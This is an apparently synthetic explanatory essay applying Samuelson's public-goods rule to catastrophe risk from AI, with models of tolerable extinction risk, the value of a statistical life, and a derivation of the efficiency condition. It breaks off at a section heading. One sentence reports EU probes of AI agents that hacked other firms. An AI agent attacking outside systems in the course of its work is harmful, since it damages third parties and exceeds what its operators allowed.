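# The Samuelson rule applied to catastrophe risk from AI

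## Why catastrophe risk from AI is a public bad

A public bad is something harmful that reaches everyone at once. Smog over a city is the usual example. Breathing it leaves no less for the neighbours, and nobody who stays in the city can avoid it. A public bad is the harmful counterpart of a public good, a concept the American economist Paul Samuelson put into mathematical form in 1954. Economists use both concepts to work out how much of something a group should have when all its members must have the same amount.

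Catastrophe risk from artificial intelligence, the probability that advanced AI kills everyone or nearly everyone in a given period, is also a public bad. Faster AI development may bring both faster economic growth and more of this risk. Everyone has to live with the same choice about how much risk to take, although people differ in what they stand to gain and how much danger they will tolerate. Under Samuelson's rule, the efficient choice depends on the total that people would give up for slightly less risk.

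### Rivalry and excludability

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if its owner can keep out people who do not pay. A loaf of bread is both, which makes it a private good. A street lamp is a public good because it is neither. A second passer-by does not dim the light for the first, and the town cannot light the pavement only for those who paid. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, also mentions mixed cases such as academic journals (excludable but not rival) and ocean fish stocks (rival but hard to keep people out of). Its examples of global public goods include a stable climate and a low risk of world war. The risk of war is the closer parallel to AI, because in both cases what people share is a probability.

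Catastrophe risk is neither rival nor excludable. If the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade were 5 percent, it would still be 5 percent for everyone after another hundred million people were born. In a conscription lottery with a fixed number of places, by contrast, each added name lowers everyone else's chance of being drafted. The risk is not excludable because a person who refuses to use AI, owns no shares in the companies and lives a thousand miles from the nearest data centre still faces the same risk. Life insurance would not help either, since this kind of catastrophe would leave no heirs to compensate and no insurer to compensate them.

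Blomquist and colleagues classify safety rather than danger. They argue that safety may be a public good even though the tools that produce it are not. A company can patent a testing method, and computing power and skilled researchers are rival. Some of the tools also make AI more capable, which gives governments a reason to keep them from competitors. They also worry that treating safety as everyone's responsibility can take pressure off the leading developers, when most of the danger may originate in a handful of countries. That is a fair political objection, but it doesn't change the classification, because a harm such as smog can be a public bad even when it all comes from one source.

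### Risk, pace and gains

Arguments about AI tend to conflate the risk, the pace of development and the gains from growth. Everyone shares the risk. The pace of development, meaning how fast or how long companies develop and use risky AI, is not itself a harm, but it is the same for everyone, so someone who would like AI to advance at half the speed cannot choose that for themselves alone. The gains are mostly private goods, because wages, profits and medical treatment go to particular people, and some get far more than others.

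All three appear in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company. Amodei hopes for cures for most major diseases within five to ten years and for much faster economic growth. He lists the dangers as loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. (Economic disruption falls outside catastrophe risk.) He recommends slowing the improvement of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

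The risk depends on how much care developers take as well as on their pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea of a dice roll with a set chance of disaster and argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models, what safeguards they install and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. The simple economic models in which a faster pace brings more growth and more risk therefore take the amount of care as given.

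How the choices of several developers combine also matters. Blomquist and colleagues describe three patterns from other global problems: contributions that add up, a single breakthrough that serves everyone, and a weakest link that endangers everyone. Catastrophe risk fits the weakest-link pattern to a large extent, so one company that slows down may lower the common risk only a little if a careless rival carries on.

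The uneven division of the gains is a current political issue. Blomquist and colleagues point out that developing countries may see safety requirements as slowing their growth, much as they saw limits on carbon emissions, and that they risk missing AI's early benefits altogether. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture given in Tasmania in May, says more bluntly that companies and states capture much of the upside of frontier technology and bear only a fraction of the downside.

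### Who sets the level of risk

As of December 2026, AI companies have most of the control over the pace of AI development. The United States has no binding federal statute on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act deals with the pace directly, by allowing limits on how fast capabilities grow, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

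The measures in place in the meantime are softer. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary may understate the government's influence. According to Hashim and colleagues, the administration's current approach already amounts to approval before release, and a White House task force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

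The European Commission has stronger powers, and since 2 August 2026 it can demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and require corrective measures. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict access to the European market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, over AI agents that hacked other firms, could open as early as December. These powers can make carelessness expensive, but using them is not the same as choosing a level of catastrophe risk.

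*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend). No regulator ordered the delay. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay set Anthropic back in that race, while any reduction in catastrophe risk benefited everyone, including its competitors. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each has a reason to keep going (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

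Some AI company employees want others to share the decision. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They asked for the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, not for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

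In November, Amodei went further and outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and outside evaluators working within the companies. It would also set a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance, and let the government pace the frontier. Amodei still opposes a pause. In September, Karpf (2026) had already objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to leaving such matters to the industry, especially to the head of the company then winning the race.

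### Does everyone face the same risk?

People may not all face exactly the same risk. The definition covers catastrophes that kill "nearly everyone", so a few people might survive, perhaps those with well-stocked shelters. A bunker would probably do little against a hostile system far more capable than its human opponents. It might help a lot against an engineered pandemic, and the Australian Treasury lecture treats AI as lowering the barriers to making one. If the risk is 4 percent and a shelter would save its owner in half of all catastrophes, the owner faces a 2 percent risk of death, and cutting the common risk by one percentage point lowers the owner's risk by only half a point.

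Some AI harms are local. A failure that brings down one region's power grid, for example, is a public bad only for the people who live there. Blomquist and colleagues expect many safety problems to appear locally at first, and they see national rules as building blocks for international ones.

How much a person loses from the same risk also depends on age. If there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe next year, a 25-year-old who would otherwise live another 55 years loses 0.55 years in expectation, or about 200 days, while an 85-year-old with six years left loses about three weeks. Over a whole century, the older person is also less likely to die in a catastrophe, because they will almost certainly die of something else before most of the danger arrives. A patient with a fatal illness may even want AI to go faster, in the hope of a cure. Amodei mentions a father who died of a disease that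 became curable a few years later.

Shelters are the serious problem for the theory because they turn part of the protection into a private good. If they worked well and were cheap enough, catastrophe risk would no longer be a pure public bad, but at present they are a marginal case. The difference between a 25-year-old and an 85-year-old doesn't pose this problem, because a public bad must reach everyone but need not hurt everyone equally. Age only changes how much each person would give up to reduce the risk. Regional harms change whose losses count, so they need a separate calculation.

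### How large is the risk?

Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, and published estimates vary widely. The Australian Treasury lecture brings several together. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 10 percent over the coming century. Grace and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, using three versions of the question. Depending on the wording, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, and between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave an answer above 10 percent. Growiec and Prettner (2025) collected estimates from researchers and industry figures that range from zero to 20 percent or more. If a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people in the world, a 5 percent chance of it would mean 400 million expected deaths, and a 20 percent chance would mean 1.6 billion.

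The figures do not all measure the same event. The survey question covered extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and people can lose power over their future without dying, so the survey's medians may overstate catastrophe risk in the narrower sense. Growiec and Prettner's range applies once advanced AI exists, while Ord's figure covers a fixed period of a century. There are also no past cases from which to estimate the risk. The lecture contrasts this with house fires, whose annual chance of about 1 in 300 comes from long experience.

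Because people disagree about how large the risk is, a refusal to pay to reduce it can reflect a person's beliefs about AI as well as their tolerance for danger. Someone who believes the risk is zero will give up nothing to reduce it, however cautious they are.

### Efficiency and what people would give up

Economists call an outcome efficient when no one can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. If everyone would accept slightly slower growth in return for slightly less risk, the present pace of AI is not efficient, because a small slowdown would make them all better off. If everyone would instead accept a little more risk for more growth, AI is moving too slowly. The efficient level of risk need not be zero, and an efficient outcome can still be very unfair.

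A person's marginal rate of substitution measures how they trade catastrophe risk against consumption, the things they buy and enjoy. It is the amount of consumption they would give up for a small reduction in the risk, divided by the size of the reduction. Someone who would give up $200 for a cut of a tenth of a percentage point has a rate of $2,000 per point. The reduction has to be small because the same person might have a very different rate for removing a large risk entirely.

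Nobody needs to ask people for these rates when the good is bread, because everyone faces the same price and buys as much as they want. With catastrophe risk, everyone gets the same amount whatever their rates, and there is no market in which they could reveal them. A company deciding how fast to develop AI doesn't have to pay for the risk it imposes on others. The Australian Treasury lecture expresses this as MSB(M) > MPB(M), where M is the effort to reduce the risk, MSB is the benefit to society of a little more effort, and MPB is the benefit to whoever makes that effort.

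Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. He argues that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, other companies become more interested in adopting it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens but argues that Anthropic's approach also draws others into the race to build superintelligence. Even at its best, the mechanism rewards the precautions that recruits and customers notice, and nothing in it makes companies choose the efficient level of risk.

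Lawsuits are the usual way to make a company pay for harm to others. Mowshowitz regards liability as vital but not enough, because the incentives are misaligned. The problem is extreme for catastrophe risk because, if the worst happened, there would be no one left to sue and no court to hear the case.

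## What one person would give up for a lower risk

No market or court puts a price on catastrophe risk, so economists work out a person's marginal rate of substitution from that person's preferences. In the simplest case, the person cares only about their own life and knows the size of the risk.

### The rate of exchange

A person consumes x and faces a catastrophe risk of p. Their utility u(x) is a number that measures how good life is for them at that level of consumption, with death counted as zero. If a catastrophe would kill them, their expected utility is (1 − p)u(x), the chance of surviving multiplied by their utility if they survive.

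Setting the utility of death to zero is a choice of scale. On that scale, u(x) is positive for anyone who prefers living to dying, and the larger it is, the more they would lose by dying.

Suppose the risk rises by a small amount Δp. The person loses u(x)Δp in expectation. Extra consumption Δx adds (1 − p)u′(x)Δx, where u′(x) is marginal utility, the gain from one more unit of consumption. The factor 1 − p appears because the person enjoys the extra consumption only if they survive. The gain exactly offsets the loss when

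Δx/Δp = u(x) / [(1 − p)u′(x)].

This ratio is the person's marginal rate of substitution between consumption and catastrophe risk. It is high for people whose lives are good and for people who gain little from extra consumption. It also rises with the risk. At the same level of consumption, it is a quarter higher at a 20 percent risk than at a risk near zero, because extra consumption is worth less to someone who is less likely to be alive to enjoy it.

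### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the rate at which a person would trade money for a lower risk of death. Despite the name, it is not the price of any particular person's life. If someone would pay an extra $1,000 for a car that cuts their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, their value of a statistical life is $10 million.

That is roughly the figure US agencies use when they set health and safety rules, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026). The US Department of Transportation has raised its figure from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. But Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on lives saved in new clean air rules, saying its past estimates were too uncertain.

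Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the $10 million figure to AI. To avoid a 1 percent risk of death, a person would pay 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000. This is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, about $85,000, but the payment protects all the person's remaining years. Spread over 40 years, it comes to $2,500 a year.

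The value of life is easier to use in theoretical work when measured in years of consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) divides $10 million by 40 remaining years to get $250,000 for a year of life, then divides that by yearly consumption of about $40,000. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of the person's consumption. This ratio is v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c), where c is consumption. It is the marginal rate of substitution at a risk near zero, expressed as a multiple of consumption.

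The estimate of 6 for v is rough. In the 2025 paper, Jones puts consumption at $56,000, which would lower v to about 4.5. Also using the Department of Transportation's 2023 value of a statistical life, $13.2 million, would raise it back to 5.9.

A figure from road and air safety may also not fit extinction at all. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares it with US spending on asteroid deflection. On a generous estimate, the country spent $3 billion to cut the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by about 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the benchmark that Jones's method would give over the same period.

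The asteroid budget is weak evidence of what individuals want, though. Chevalier cites a survey in which 60 percent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge. A country that deflects asteroids also protects everyone else, so each government has a reason to leave the job to others. The $10 million figure is limited too, because it comes from small, familiar risks and doesn't measure any special horror people may feel at the end of humanity as opposed to their own death.

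### When to stop a risky AI

Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) analyzes how long people should use an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. While the AI runs, consumption grows from c₀ at rate g, and the chance of survival falls at rate δ. After T years, consumption is c₀e^(gT) and the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−δT).

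To keep the mathematics simple, the model assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once. If people survive, they enjoy the higher consumption from then on. The only variable to choose is T.

One more year of AI brings a chance δ of losing u(c). It also brings extra consumption of gc, and each unit of that is worth u′(c). It makes sense to carry on while the gain exceeds the loss, and to stop when δu(c) = gcu′(c). Rearranged, the stopping rule is

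v(c) = g/δ.

The marginal rate of substitution leads to the same rule. Another year adds δ(1 − p) to the total risk, because the AI can only kill people who have survived so far. The 1 − p cancels with the same factor in the denominator of the marginal rate of substitution. Population size and the discount rate also cancel, since they multiply the loss and the gain equally. If people are identical, the best choice for everyone is therefore the one each person would make alone.

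Jones tries a growth rate g of 10 percent, about five times the usual American rate, and a risk δ of 1 percent, so g/δ is 10. Since v starts at 6, the growth is worth the danger at first. As people become richer, their lives become more valuable to them, and they should stop accepting the danger once v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, their risk aversion.

| Risk aversion, γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total risk accepted |
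|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At γ = 1, a person would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction in return for 55 times as much consumption. At γ = 2, they would stop using the AI after four and a half years.

If δ is 2 percent instead, the ratio g/δ is 5. That is below 6, so nobody should use the AI at all, whatever their γ. Jones calls both values of δ "completely made up", yet changing from one to the other cuts the time the AI should run from 40 years to none. The break-even yearly risk is about 1.7 percent, but this also depends on v. If a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption instead of 6, a person with γ = 1 would run even the AI with a 2 percent yearly risk for five years and accept a total risk of nearly 10 percent.

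### Why risk aversion matters so much

Jones uses a standard utility function, u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which becomes ū + log c when γ is 1. The parameter γ sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death, and Jones chooses ū for each γ so that v equals 6 at today's average consumption.

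If today's average consumption is 1, then at γ = 1 utility today is 6 and each doubling of consumption adds 0.69. Utility has no upper limit, so enough growth can outweigh almost any danger. At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Utility today is again 6, but the first doubling adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and no increase in consumption can add more than 1. A person with 6 to lose and at most 1 to gain should refuse any gamble with a chance of death above one in seven, however much consumption it offers.

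The stopping times follow from the same arithmetic. At γ = 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold for v to go from 6 to 10. At γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, and a 57 percent increase in consumption is enough.

Jones also considers a yes-or-no decision on whether to adopt AI that would permanently raise growth from 2 percent to 10 percent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone at the outset. The highest acceptable risk is 35 percent when γ is just above 1, 4.9 percent when γ is 2 and 1.9 percent when γ is 3. If AI instead delivered infinite consumption immediately, the limit at γ = 2 would rise only to 7.1 percent. This is half of one in seven because ordinary growth would eventually bring people part of the same gain without the risk.

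Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find far lower limits for cautious people. They find that if AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and people discount the future at 3 percent a year, the highest tolerable risk of immediate extinction is 45 percent at γ = 1, 0.28 percent at γ = 1.5 and about 0.001 percent at γ = 2. Faster growth barely raises the limit for cautious people. At γ = 1.5, growth of 40 percent a year raises it only to 0.30 percent.

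Most of the gap between the two papers comes from the value of life. Jones fixes the value of a year of life at six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption and let the value of life follow from γ. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean someone could subsist on about a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption at γ = 1, about 430 at γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 at γ = 2. At the highest of these values, a person would give up nearly 5 percent of a year's consumption to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing that year, which is not how real people behave.

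It is therefore hard to believe that the limit of 0.001 percent describes anyone's actual preferences. Jones's formula gives a limit of about 10 percent at γ = 1.5, the value that Growiec and Prettner consider realistic. But in both papers, tolerance for risk falls sharply somewhere between γ = 1 and γ = 2, the range where the estimates are least certain. Growiec and Prettner urge caution because in this kind of utility function, one number determines both how people spread consumption over time and how they take risks with their lives. Nobody knows whether these two preferences are linked when human survival is at stake.

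### Longer life as part of the gain

AI may benefit people more by lowering death rates than by raising consumption. Jones repeats the yes-or-no calculation assuming that successful AI also halves the ordinary death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent. The highest acceptable risks of extinction are then as follows.

| Risk aversion, γ | 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate unchanged | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
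|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, the limit rises from 4.9 to 29 percent when longer life is included. Jones explains that longer life comes "in the same units" as existential risk. Both change the chance of being alive. Someone who faces a yearly death rate m from ordinary causes and a yearly risk δ from AI survives T years with probability e^(−(δ+m)T), so survival depends only on the sum of the two rates. Consumption affects welfare through the utility function, and a large gain in consumption produces a proportionally much smaller gain in utility.

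Jones discounts future years at an effective rate of 1 percent. Adding the death rate raises this to 2 percent without AI and 1.5 percent with it, so the life ahead is worth u/0.02 without AI and u/0.015 with it, which is a third more. A person would therefore accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 25 percent to get the longer life, even if consumption didn't change at all. The figures in the table are a few points above 25 because AI also makes people richer.

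Halving the death rate is a strong assumption, however, because in this model it doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. If AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, longer life would justify a risk of about 5 percent.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the much stronger assumption that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. People who now have 40 years left on average could then expect about 1,400. If the choice is between launching such an AI immediately and never launching it, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where p is the probability of catastrophe. This holds for p up to 97 percent. Bostrom, a philosopher, compares the decision to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

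The 97 percent figure is for someone who values a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the acceptable risk falls to about 44 percent. That is still very high, and it depends on medicine that does not exist. Even when the acceptable risk is high, Bostrom finds that delaying launch is often better if waiting makes AI safer. The best delay is usually months or a few years, but it is much longer when the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

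### Why people differ

The risk a person would accept depends heavily on income. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the average, and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the poorer person would run Jones's AI for about 11 years and accept a total risk of 11 percent, while the richer person would not start it. Jones likewise concludes that poor countries, and poor people in rich ones, would accept more risk because higher consumption would still improve their lives a lot.

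People with the same income can also have different values of γ. Growiec and Prettner suspect that political leaders and the heads of AI companies, whose decisions matter most at the moment, are exceptionally willing to gamble with existential risk, or feel that competition forces them to.

In Jones's stopping model, age doesn't change how much risk a person should accept. An old person has fewer years to lose but also fewer years in which to enjoy higher consumption, and the two effects cancel because remaining years multiply both sides of the calculation. Age does matter if AI can extend life. If AI would give everyone 20 extra years, a 25-year-old with 55 years left could accept a risk of up to 27 percent without lowering their life expectancy, while an 85-year-old with six years left could accept up to 77 percent.

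Older people also lose more by waiting. An 85-year-old probably won't live through a ten-year delay that makes AI safer, while a 25-year-old almost certainly will. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should, other things equal, want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. This assumes that people care only about themselves. Grandparents may prefer a delay for their grandchildren's sake, and young people may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. Bostrom guesses that these two effects roughly balance.

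People will also get different shares of the gains. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 percent and average consumption grows by 10 percent a year. A worker whose consumption grows by only 5 percent has a ratio of g to δ of 5 and would want no risky AI. A worker whom AI makes poorer would object to AI even if it were safe.

Chen (2026) explores that last case in *Hedging the Singularity*, a paper that AI agents largely wrote to a human's outline. In its main example, total consumption jumps by half but the typical household's share of it halves, leaving the household 25 percent poorer. If the household can't insure itself by buying a stake in the AI companies that gain, it may rationally want to block AI that would benefit society as a whole. Chen notes that this result holds only when there is no risk of extinction. Still, it shows that people can oppose fast AI because of their place in the economy,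 without any special fear of death.

### Paying for safety and being paid for danger

There are two ways to price a change in risk that is not small. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get rid of a risk they already face. Willingness to accept is the least they would take in return for bearing a new risk. Willingness to pay can't exceed the person's wealth, but willingness to accept can, because someone else pays it.

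The gap can be very large. The table below shows both amounts, as a share of the person's consumption for the rest of their life, for someone with average consumption, γ = 2 and v = 6.

| Catastrophe risk | Would give up to remove it | Would demand to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 14% | 46% | 4,200% |
| 15% | 47% | no amount is enough |

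At a 1 percent risk, the share of consumption a person would give up to remove the risk is nearly the same as the increase they would want for accepting it. At 10 percent, they would give up a little over a third of their consumption to remove the risk, but would want it tripled to accept the risk. Above one in seven, or about 14.3 percent, no increase would be enough. With γ = 1, a large enough increase would persuade the person to accept any risk short of certain death. They would accept a 10 percent risk for not quite twice their present consumption, and a 50 percent risk for about 400 times as much.

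People are willing to pay more to lower the risk if they expect to be richer. Growiec and Prettner calculate that, with γ = 1 and growth of 30 percent a year, it would be worth permanently giving up 87.5 percent of consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Today's population could not live on an eighth of what it consumes, but at that rate of growth, an eighth would exceed all of today's consumption within seven years.

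The choice between the two measures depends on what rights people start with. If everyone has a right not to be put in danger, AI developers would have to offer people enough to accept the danger, and for a large risk there may be no such offer. If developers have a right to go ahead, the people at risk would have to pay them to stop, and could offer only what they can afford. The two measures are nearly equal for very small changes in risk. For a change of a hundredth of a percentage point, the person in the table would give up, or demand, about 0.06 percent of their consumption, and both amounts match the marginal rate of substitution.

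## Adding up what everyone would give up

A cut in catastrophe risk benefits everyone at once, so its value to a society is the sum of what each member would give up for it. Under the Samuelson rule, when risk is at an efficient level, this sum equals the growth the society would lose by making the cut.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose person i consumes xᵢ and has expected utility (1 − p)uᵢ(xᵢ). The utility function uᵢ can differ from person to person, but everyone faces the same risk p. Total consumption, Σxᵢ, cannot exceed F(p), the most the economy can provide if people tolerate a risk of p and survive. F rises with p because a society that tolerates more risk can develop AI faster and spend less on safety.

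To find an efficient outcome, hold everyone's expected utility fixed except person 1's, and make person 1 as well off as possible. The standard method is to maximize a Lagrangian, an expression that combines the aim with the limits on it:

L = Σλᵢ(1 − p)uᵢ(xᵢ) + μ[F(p) − Σxᵢ].

The weight λᵢ is 1 for person 1, and for everyone else it depends on the utility they must reach. The multiplier μ is the value of one more unit of total consumption.

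At the best point, a tiny change in anyone's consumption or in the risk makes no difference to L. This gives two conditions:

λᵢ(1 − p)uᵢ′(xᵢ) = μ for every person i, and

Σλᵢuᵢ(xᵢ) = μF′(p).

Under the first condition, one more unit of consumption has the same weighted value whoever receives it. Under the second, the weighted harm from a little more risk equals the value of the extra consumption it brings. Solving the first condition for λᵢ and putting the result into the second makes μ cancel:

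Σ uᵢ(xᵢ) / [(1 − p)uᵢ′(xᵢ)] = F′(p).

Each term on the left is one person's marginal rate of substitution (MRS), so the rule is

ΣMRSᵢ = F′(p).

For each unit of risk reduction, the left side is the total consumption people would be willing to give up, and the right side is the consumption the economy would lose.

A society of three people shows why any gap between the two sides is wasteful. Suppose Ana would give up $100 for a small cut in the risk, Ben $300 and Carla $600, and the cut would cost $700 in lost growth. None of them would pay $700 alone, but together they value the cut at $1,000. If Ana pays $70, Ben $210 and Carla $420, they cover the cost and all three are better off. If the cut would instead cost $1,200, they should accept slightly more risk. The extra $1,200 of growth could pay Ana $120, Ben $360 and Carla $720, more than each needs as compensation.

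The weights λᵢ have dropped out, so the rule holds at every efficient outcome, however wealth is distributed. The efficient level of risk can still depend on that distribution.

If people are identical, the rule becomes the stopping rule from Jones's model of a risky AI. With n people who each consume c, the left side is n times one person's rate, and the right side is n times the growth in c per unit of risk. The n cancels, leaving v(c) = g/δ.

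When reducing the risk means slowing growth, the size of the population cancels out because every person gives up something. But a $100 billion research project costs the same whether it protects a million people or a billion, so the more people it protects, the easier it is to justify.

### Vertical and horizontal addition

For a private good such as bread, each person's own rate equals the price. If a loaf costs $3, everyone buys bread until one more loaf is worth only $3 to them. They all pay the same price but may buy different quantities. To find total demand at that price, economists add the quantities, so four loaves for Ana and two for Ben make six. This is called horizontal addition because demand diagrams put quantity on the horizontal axis and price on the vertical axis.

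People get the same quantity of a public good but value it differently, so economists add up their values for a given quantity, which is called vertical addition. In *Public Goods*, a set of lecture slides from Bocconi University, Ben and Jerry must decide how many cookies to give up for a missile. If Ben would give up three cookies for one more missile and Jerry would give up five, the missile is worth building as long as they have to give up fewer than eight in total.

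The same diagram works for catastrophe risk if the horizontal axis measures safety. Each person has a curve that shows what they would give up for a little more safety at each level. Adding the curves vertically shows what everyone together would give up, and the efficient level of safety is where this total equals the cost of a little more safety.

Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, calls this picture "An Intriguing, but Generally Illegal Diagram". A person's marginal rate of substitution depends on their private consumption as well as on the public good, so drawing the curves requires first assuming how private consumption is divided. The exception is when utility is quasilinear, because a person's rate then doesn't depend on their wealth. Quasilinear utility poorly describes preferences about catastrophe risk, because people will generally pay more for safety as they get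 richer.

### Where the rule came from

The idea is older than Samuelson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces it to John Stuart Mill, the Italian Ugo Mazzola and the Swede Knut Wicksell. Wicksell published a theory of just taxation in 1896, and Erik Lindahl developed it in 1919. Bowen (1943), in *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources*, worked out the ideal output of what he called social goods and asked whether voting could achieve it. According to Bergstrom, both Lindahl and Bowen understood that the sum of the marginal rates of substitution must equal the marginal cost. Bowen also drew the diagram with vertical addition, assuming "a correct distribution of income".

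Samuelson gave the theory its general mathematical form in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*, published in 1954. The paper is only two and a half pages long, as Pickhardt (2006) notes in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*. Samuelson presented the theory in diagrams a year later in *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure*, which credits Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years.

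Critics soon objected that hardly anything governments provide fits the definition of a pure public good. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, describes how the economist Stephen Enke pointed out that people compete for the use of roads, hospitals and even air defence. Samuelson agreed that the pure public good was an extreme case and that most government activities were a blend. Reducing catastrophe risk is closer to the extreme than Enke's examples, because a lower chance of extinction leaves nobody with less protection, whereas an anti-aircraft gun that protects one city leaves another exposed.

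### What the rule assumes

The rule holds only at an interior solution, where the best level of risk is neither the lowest nor the highest available and everyone has some private consumption. Otherwise, the two sides need not be equal. For example, with Jones's AI at a yearly risk of 2 percent, the best choice is not to start, and v is 6 while g/δ is 5.

Bergstrom explains that any interior efficient outcome must satisfy the Samuelson condition, but that satisfying it guarantees efficiency only under further assumptions about the shape of preferences and of what the economy can produce. Without those assumptions, the condition can hold at the worst level of risk instead of the best.

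This can happen in Jones's model if people are unusually willing to gamble. If γ is 0.5, with v again equal to 6 today and g/δ equal to 5, v falls as people get richer, unlike in the cases where γ is 1 or more. It reaches 5 after almost six years, so the rule holds at that point. But stopping then is the worst choice people could make. It gives them an expected utility of 5.94, compared with 6 if they never start the AI, and if they carry on, expected utility eventually rises without limit.

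Samuelson also assumed lump-sum taxes and transfers, which take a fixed amount from each person and don't change how much they work or what they buy. A government can use these to turn a gain in total value into a gain for each person. In *Commodities and Public Goods with Redistributive Concerns*, a Harvard lecture, the government does this by charging people their own marginal rates of substitution. Real governments don't know those rates, and real taxes discourage work and spending.

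Spataro (2015), in *Market failures*, follows Atkinson and Stern in working out how the rule changes if the government can tax only commodities. The cost side must then include the distortions the taxes cause, and the benefit side must account for the public good's effect on tax revenue. If raising a dollar costs taxpayers $1.30, a $100 billion safety programme has to be worth at least $130 billion. Slowing AI development needs no tax, but compensating the people who lose most from the delay would require one.

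Even when every assumption holds, the rule can only be used to test whether an outcome is efficient. Samuelson wrote in 1954, in a passage that Hammond quotes, "The solution 'exists'; the problem is how to 'find' it". The rule provides no way to discover what billions of people would give up, and people may have reasons to hide it.

### A small cut worth $340 billion

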